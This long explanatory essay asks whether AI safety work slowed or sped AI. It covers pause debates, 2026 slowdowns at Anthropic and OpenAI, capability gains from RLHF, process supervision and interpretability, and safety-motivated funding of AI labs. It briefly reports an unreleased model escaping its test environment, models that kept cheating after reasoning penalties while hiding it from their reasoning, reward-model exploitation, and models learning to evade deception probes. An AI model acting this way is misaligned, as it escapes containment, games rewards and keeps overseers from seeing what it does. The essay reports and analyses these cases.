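Grace says her numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on the one that makes losing to a rival no better than extinction. If losing to a rival meant a loss of less than two units instead of ten, a player should hold back at a 50% risk even against a rival who races. People who think a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as human extinction have reason to race at levels of risk where others should stop. The game also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If competition makes developers skip tests,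 one player's restraint makes everyone safer, even though that player still loses the race.

Grace thinks cooperation doesn't always require a treaty. Developers who come to believe that AI will probably kill them may hold back for their own sake, or because their colleagues disapprove of continuing. She adds that if China is the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

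### A pause can build up an overhang

The safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to Grace's essay, arguing that slowing down would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. While developers hold off from training bigger models, chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. Whoever trains the next big model can use all of these gains at once.

As a rough illustration, suppose cheaper chips double the computing power that a fixed budget buys every two years, and better methods double what developers can do with that computing power every year. After a two-year pause, the same budget goes eight times as far. People would then face one large jump in capabilities, without having learned from the models that would have come in between. An AI that escaped would also have more hardware to run on.

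The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, when the model learns from a huge quantity of data, from November to January. Its small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so new methods could accumulate. But on the figures above, six weeks adds only about 13%. An overhang is a much stronger objection to a pause of several years, unless the pause also limits research and chip production.

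Anthropic is also testing a rule that slows the research itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security work but not to improve future models. Amodei wants a law that would extend this waiting period to 60 to 90 days. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, such a rule reduces the overhang, because fewer new methods accumulate during the wait.

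A pause can also be worth some overhang if people learn enough from the models they already have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because looking for alignment risks in the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This view suits Amodei, who spent the years since 2023 building models, but it also fits the idea that researchers learn most from systems that are nearly dangerous.

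### Only the careful slow down

Shah also objected that campaigns for restraint tend to penalise the developers who care most about safety. For example, public pressure might lead to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building AGI. Those limits would bind companies with large safety teams, while a company that dismissed AGI and claimed to be making useful tools might escape them.

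A law can stop developers from escaping it by relabeling their products if it covers models according to what they can do. Something similar happened in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Neither company could escape the rules by changing how it described its product. But these restrictions affected access to finished models, and regulators would find it harder to spot a dangerous model while a company was still training it in private.

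Careful developers could also lose influence. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices pressure other companies to copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company but admits that it still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to race for first place. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race.

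In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is reasonable for a company that sees AI as moderately risky and thinks losing the race would be a disaster. But if every company adopts the policy while leads are only a few months long, hardly any will pause. The old pledge also gave rivals some reason to expect Anthropic to hold back, which matters if they would then hold back too.

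### What two companies did alone

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying pretraining by at least six weeks and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training, and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

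Some of this work is useful even if no other company slows down. Better security makes it harder for a careless rival to steal a model and catch up. Still, a count of security problems doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe has fallen, and this count comes from Anthropic.

OpenAI had paused some of its training earlier in the year, but only after safety problems arose. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused again. It also dropped plans to release the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of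 the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, that the September pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

These cases show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing, which weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, although one morning's share price is poor evidence of how a long pause would affect the company. The companies have not shown that they would stop for a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

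### What they have asked to do together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By Willison's count it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask anyone to stop or pause, because they believe no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried and want a way to slow down together, but weak evidence that slowing down alone is useless, since people who work at these companies have an obvious reason to believe that.

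In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, much as resident supervisors monitor some banks.

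The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. In a November essay, Pachocki proposed that they all stay below a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One of his suggested measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress in that period came from training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki wants to combine several measures. According to Exame, his essay did not announce any agreement between companies.

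Verification also requires companies to reveal things that could help their rivals. OpenAI took that risk when it published its perplexity figures. Anthropic gave METR access but heavily redacted its report. Inspectors could keep such details secret, but each company would then have to trust the inspectors' word about the others.

Agreement between countries looks harder still. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leaders called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's leaders have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei is asking China to slow down while also seeking to restrict its access to advanced chips and keep the United States and its allies ahead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He thinks narrower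 agreements are possible, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A joint speed limit on AI that improves itself would be much harder, he says in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

Many critics suspect the companies' motives. A columnist in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) suggests that they may want to escape a ruinously expensive race, form a cartel, or head off outside regulation, but he supports a slowdown anyway. Others see the proposal as marketing for Anthropic's stock market launch. Congressman Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and wants to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

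Companies could slow AI down even if their motives were selfish. A cartel normally does harm by restricting output, but here restricting output is the aim. Companies that wanted to save money by racing less would also have a good reason to keep an agreement to slow down. However, they might write rules that keep out new competitors, or set the limits just above what they already planned to build. A company that delays a model on its own, before its rivals have agreed to anything, gives better evidence that it is sincere.

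## Safety research that made AI systems more capable

Some training methods that researchers developed for safety now help make AI products worth paying for. How much a method sped up AI depends on what it added to capabilities and what others would have done without it. Researchers can often measure the added capabilities by comparing models trained with and without the method. Estimates of what others would have done depend on who else was working on similar ideas and how soon they might have succeeded.

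### Judging behaviour instead of writing a score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. This works well in a game that keeps score. It's much harder to score how well a table has been cleaned, and a program trained on a bad score may earn plenty of reward without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this problem with the fear that AI will pursue goals that differ from ours. They wanted people to be able to teach a goal by recognising good behaviour, even if those people couldn't define the goal.

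In their method, which became known as RLHF, a person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains on the reward model's scores, so it can practise for thousands of hours without a person watching. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

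e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

People have to keep comparing new clips as the program improves. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

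With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned eight movement tasks almost as well as they did from the true score. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The program matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of the seven Atari games tested, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert.

The safety purpose and the capability gain were hard to separate even then. A program that can learn tasks nobody knows how to score is both easier to direct and more capable, and one aim of the paper was to extend what machine learning could do.

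Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues made this work with large neural networks and cut the human judgment needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Somebody else would probably have done this eventually, since both ingredients were public. But it might have taken a while if, as Christiano recalls, most researchers thought it impractical.

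### The three steps of InstructGPT

Moving RLHF from robots to language models took several years. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2017 prototype with a language model did not look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI finished its first full RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training language models.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. That isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to fix this, and also to make the model more truthful and less harmful. They hired about 40 contractors and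 trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers that the models had given to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

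OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for that version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

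Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

The contractors judged which answer they liked better, mostly on writing tasks and open questions, so their preference for the small model doesn't show that it knew more or reasoned better than the large one. RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into the third step recovered much of the loss, but not all of it.

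Careful prompting also narrowed the gap. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to follow, so a skilled user could already get some of the improvement from the older model. RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use, which attracts customers without making a model better at, say, designing a weapon.

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a text the user supplies, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which gives some support to Nielsen's worry that alignment in the narrow sense also helps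 people with bad intentions.

Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions, without any particular concern for safety. In 2021 they published FLAN and T0, two large collections of ordinary language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these collections, it performed slightly worse than it did after only the first of InstructGPT's three training steps, and far worse than InstructGPT itself. Without RLHF, companies would therefore still have had assistants that followed instructions, but probably less useful ones for a while.

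### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) says it trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies. The underlying model had finished its main training in early 2022.

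MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January, and said that Google was rushing to release its own chatbot. If RLHF caused that reaction, it sped up AI development far more than the cost of the research would suggest.

One commenter on Christiano's essay compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He doubted that others would have done the same work soon, because the only other capabilities-focused company to build the necessary training system in the years after GPT-3 was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot, Sparrow, on human feedback by September 2022, but this hardly weakens his argument, because one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had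 led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it was a free, simple chatbot, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have got a very similar result without any reinforcement learning, by having the model imitate good conversations. As evidence, he mentioned comparisons in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which didn't.

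That comparison understates what human feedback contributed, because the older model had already benefited from people scoring its answers. It was trained on human demonstrations and "highly scored model samples", according to a description quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model trained only on demonstrations, people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. The scoring probably mattered a good deal, while the reinforcement learning that followed may have added less.

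Christiano also objected that if people credit RLHF with $10 billion, and Microsoft's money and Google's decisions with similar sums, the total will far exceed the entire growth in AI investment. This is a useful warning against giving each cause too much credit, but counterfactual effects can add up to more than 100%. If a chatbot needed both a well-behaved model and a simple website to succeed, removing either would have prevented its success, so each has the full counterfactual effect.

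He expected the public to realize how capable AI had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by less than four months. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, so we can't tell from its reception what would have happened without the method. A rougher chatbot would probably have appeared around the same time, but nobody knows whether 100 million people would have tried it in two months.

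### How developers train models now

Companies go beyond InstructGPT's three steps when they train their best models today. They still begin with pretraining, but they now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check. The program might run a model's code against tests, or compare its answer to a maths problem with the correct one. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as critical to the recent success of language models, because such checks are reliable and cheap to run. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a truthful essay, developers often use another language model to grade the answer.

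Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need human preferences. It is more like the earlier game-playing programs that learned from a score than like RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because it gave companies early practice at running reinforcement learning on large language models.

### Rewarding each step

A model can get a maths problem right by bad reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. If developers reward only the final answer, they also reward those mistakes. Process supervision instead rewards each correct step of the reasoning. Its safety purpose is to train models to reason in ways people can follow and approve of, so that they don't learn to reach a goal by any method that works.

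In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step, called process supervision, using school maths problems. The two gave a similar share of correct answers, but process supervision led to fewer reasoning errors. A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Their reward model scored a solution by estimating the chance that each step was correct and multiplying these chances together. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 30% reduces the score to 0.25.

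The OpenAI researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose the best. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when they used a reward model trained only on final answers. They called this a negative alignment tax.

The published record supports only a weak version of the claim that process supervision led to later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, appeared in September 2024. Lightman and several of his co-authors helped to create it, so the earlier research at least gave some of its builders relevant experience. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, but didn't say whether it had rewarded individual steps.

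The strongest evidence against a direct link came four months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek had tried process reward models without success. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. An experimental version trained this way improved from solving about 16% of the problems on a difficult maths competition to about 71%.

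Developers can therefore build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. But DeepSeek had o1 as proof that such a model was possible, and process supervision may have helped OpenAI build one sooner. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it did, so reasoning models are not a clear case of safety research speeding up capabilities.

### Feedback from AI instead of people

Human judgment is slow and expensive, and people may not be able to check the work of AI that knows more than they do. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does part of the judging. People write a short list of principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, rewrites it, and is then trained on the revised answer. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices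 are used to train a reward model, as human choices are in RLHF.

Anthropic aimed to make models less harmful without making them evasive, and to begin working out how AI could help people supervise stronger AI. It still used human ratings for helpfulness. Its contractors judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and the model explained its refusals more often.

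AI feedback added to capabilities mainly by making feedback cheaper. In 2023, researchers at Google trained models to summarise text using either AI or human feedback, and people liked the two sets of summaries equally well. Developers can collect millions of ratings from a model, on any subject, without hiring anyone. They now use AI models to judge responses to a wide range of open-ended tasks, not just to judge whether responses are harmless.

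But others had the same reason to save money. In the month Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a team led from the University of Washington showed that GPT-3 could write its own examples of instructions and answers, and that training on them made it much better at following instructions. The team wanted to reduce the need for human writers. Once language models were good enough to judge and write, developers were bound to use them for both, so Constitutional AI probably brought AI feedback forward by months at most.

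### Interpretability as a training tool

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers have mostly used it to inspect models that others have already trained, for example to look for signs of deception. But it can also improve capabilities. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, found that deleting the parts of a model that store memorised facts improved its performance on some reasoning tasks.

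In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million in new funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and a plan to put more effort into training. Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, explains the idea, which he calls intentional design, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

A model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate would get better at maths but also start to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the change that each example would make to the model into labelled parts, so the developer could keep the improvement in maths without the pirate speech. Simply blocking the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire reports that it has methods that avoid this, though it has withheld some details for commercial and safety reasons.

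The approach is meant to improve safety by stopping models from learning unintended lessons. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, and a developer who saw this happening could intervene. But McGrath also expects the approach to let models learn from fewer examples and to give "a dramatically better return to scale". If he is right, it would make capable models cheaper to train. He writes that Goodfire isn't trying to build a superintelligence, but other companies could use the methods it publishes to build one.

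### An experiment on hallucinations

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire tested one form of this on hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with confidence. They used Gemma, a small open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

Gemma wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers used the results to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe located claims in the text, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemma to score higher.

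The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections dealt with false claims directly | 13 |

The headline reduction therefore came more from the probes than from the training. The trained model hallucinated only 10% less than before when it ran without the probes, while the untrained model hallucinated about 31% less with them. The full result also required Gemma to write 32 possible corrections each time and use the one with the best score. The detector still missed 44% of the false claims, and the system mishandled 42% of those it caught.

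Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The training did not noticeably improve Gemma's general capabilities. Its average score on ten standard benchmarks was 63.4% both before and after, and the largest change was a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge. Gemma also didn't become more accurate by saying less, since each answer still contained about 63 factual claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance.

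The benchmarks may have missed a change in Gemma's best performance, because the original model scored only 23% on one maths test in the researchers' set-up, compared with a published score of 84%. Gemini also supplied the training labels and graded the results, so any mistakes it made consistently would count as successes. Still, this safety method showed a measurable benefit and no sign of a general gain in capabilities, and critics of safety research should count it alongside RLHF.

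Its later effects could be larger, because developers lack easily computed rewards for many other kinds of open-ended task. If probes could recognise good research plans, for example, the same method might train a model to write better ones. But FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published a study of similar training methods a couple of days later, so the general idea would probably have appeared at about the same time without Goodfire's experiment.

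### Training a model against its own detector

Many safety researchers think nobody should train models to avoid triggering a deception probe. If a probe can detect deception, developers can use it to check whether a finished model is deceptive. If they also train the model not to trigger the probe, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way the probe doesn't detect, in which case a dangerous model would pass the test.

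OpenAI has seen a version of this with models that cheat on tasks, as discussed in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. When OpenAI penalised a model for written reasoning that included plans to cheat, the model cheated less at first. Later it cheated again, but no longer mentioned this in its reasoning.

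Goodfire's main precaution was to attach the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy read the corrections that the model in training had written, and the probes scored the copy's internal activity. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity. It could still have found wording that fooled the probes, but giving better corrections seems to have been easier. The probes still worked when the researchers attached them to the trained model, and the researchers used Gemini's web searches as a separate check that the corrections were right.

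McGrath says that the most direct alternative fails almost at once when researchers use the probe's own internal calculations to adjust the model. FAR.AI's study also found set-ups in which models learned to evade the detector. When Goodfire trained its model for too long, the model started to write nonsense, so the researchers stopped. Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion might appear with more training.

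The result is also hard to extend to the cases that matter most. Developers can look up a claim about biology, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model is hiding its intentions, which is why they wanted a probe. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive at the current level of understanding, and that there may be some things they should never be used for. McGrath wouldn't use them on a frontier model yet, because he doesn't want to undermine the plans of companies such as Anthropic to use interpretability as a final test.

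He suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and keeping a different set for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute, because developers would run them constantly, while the tests could be slow and thorough. But many of today's tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent ideas, so a model that learned to evade one of them might also evade others it was never trained against.

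## AI companies founded or funded in the name of safety

People worried about AI may have sped it up less through training methods than by deliberately building bigger models. Christiano thinks the bigger models account for almost all of their effect, and building those takes a company. Such people helped to found or finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are now among the most capable in the world.

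### DeepMind's first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which Legg already thought might be disastrous. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, saying that nobody can make a machine safe without some idea of how it will work. One reader objected that studying a design is not the same as building it.

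Worry about AI also helped DeepMind raise money. Hassabis won the backing of the investor Peter Thiel after meeting him at an annual AI conference that Thiel funded and Yudkowsky hosted, according to LittleSis, an online database of links between powerful people. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, told Edge that he started reading Yudkowsky in 2009 and took from him the argument that powerful AI will turn out well only if people work to make it so. Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served as an investor director, according to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020).

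In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn said he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". He had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety, but by then he thought he had failed.

Investing in an AI company to displace investors who are careless about safety works only if the company would otherwise have taken the same sum from somebody else. If it accepts both investments, it just has more to spend. An investor with a 1% stake also has little say in what the company does next, including whether it is sold, as DeepMind was to Google in 2014.

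Tallinn denies that AI would have come much more slowly without his money, but he accepts the criticism that many investors reasoning this way could together make a difference. If twenty investors each assume that the other nineteen will pay anyway, all twenty pay, although the company might have struggled if all had refused. Tallinn has noticed that other rich people worried about AI roughly share his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He also told Edge that everyone on the causal path to a new technology, including funders, shares responsibility for making it beneficial.

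### OpenAI's charter and the $30 million grant

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they distrusted Google's control of DeepMind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence over AGI's effects. OpenAI itself judges when a rival qualifies for its help, and so far it has kept competing.

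In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

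Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few companies that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It believed such a company could give safety researchers somewhere to work and make their concerns more respectable. It also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

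Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work consisted of advancing the state of the art, but it did not discuss whether its $30 million grant would make AI arrive sooner, perhaps because it expected AI progress to be good for society overall. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which companies mattered, so its information about OpenAI came partly from people who worked there.

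Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, the company must instead have been getting an endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. But the money may have mattered too. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make the grant roughly a fifth of the total.

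### What the grant changed

A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant kept OpenAI a pure non-profit for a little longer.

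Another commenter replied that OpenAI still had to produce something impressive before its money ran out, and offered a simple model in which each $1 million buys one experiment with a 1% chance of a spectacular result. With about $105 million from other donors, OpenAI would have had a 65% chance of at least one success, and the $30 million grant would have raised that to 74%. But if OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion its founders had announced, the grant would have made almost no difference. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI research company, disputed the model. They said investors there had responded to a good story and smaller milestones, so a shortage of money would have meant a lower valuation rather than failure.

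It's harder to say what the board seat achieved, because a single director's influence is difficult to trace. The same commenter says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board, which by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, dismissed Altman as chief executive. But even a board majority could not control the company once its staff and investors opposed them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

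### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted a language model good enough for people to give it feedback on their values. He urged the company to scale up its models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Amodei and his allies fell out with Sam Altman over that decision and over how Altman treated people who disagreed with him, and they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They have described the split as a dispute about safety, but Hao thinks it was also about power.

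Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also gave money to AI safety, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

Anthropic gave its reasons for building large models in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published in March 2023. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that methods such as Constitutional AI and debate don't work on small models. It acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that vital research would go much more slowly if careful researchers worked only on systems far behind the frontier.

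This is a good argument for having access to strong models, but it's expensive to follow. According to an investor presentation that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best at the time and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Donors don't usually give that much. A company that has to raise it from ordinary investors needs products that customers prefer to its rivals', which can force it to lead the frontier even if it initially wanted only to stay near it.

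### What Anthropic published and what others say they heard

In *Core Views*, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun offering Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed. In an early interview, its leadership said the company shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than others or add to the hype.

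Anthropic did not promise in these statements never to release the best model, but some people say they heard something close to that in private. Moskovitz came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. One critic reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

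Anthropic's first two releases fit that policy. Claude 2 could process much longer documents than its rivals, but it was weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as an advance on the best models available. In October the company became the first leading AI company to offer a model that could operate a computer, though not very well.

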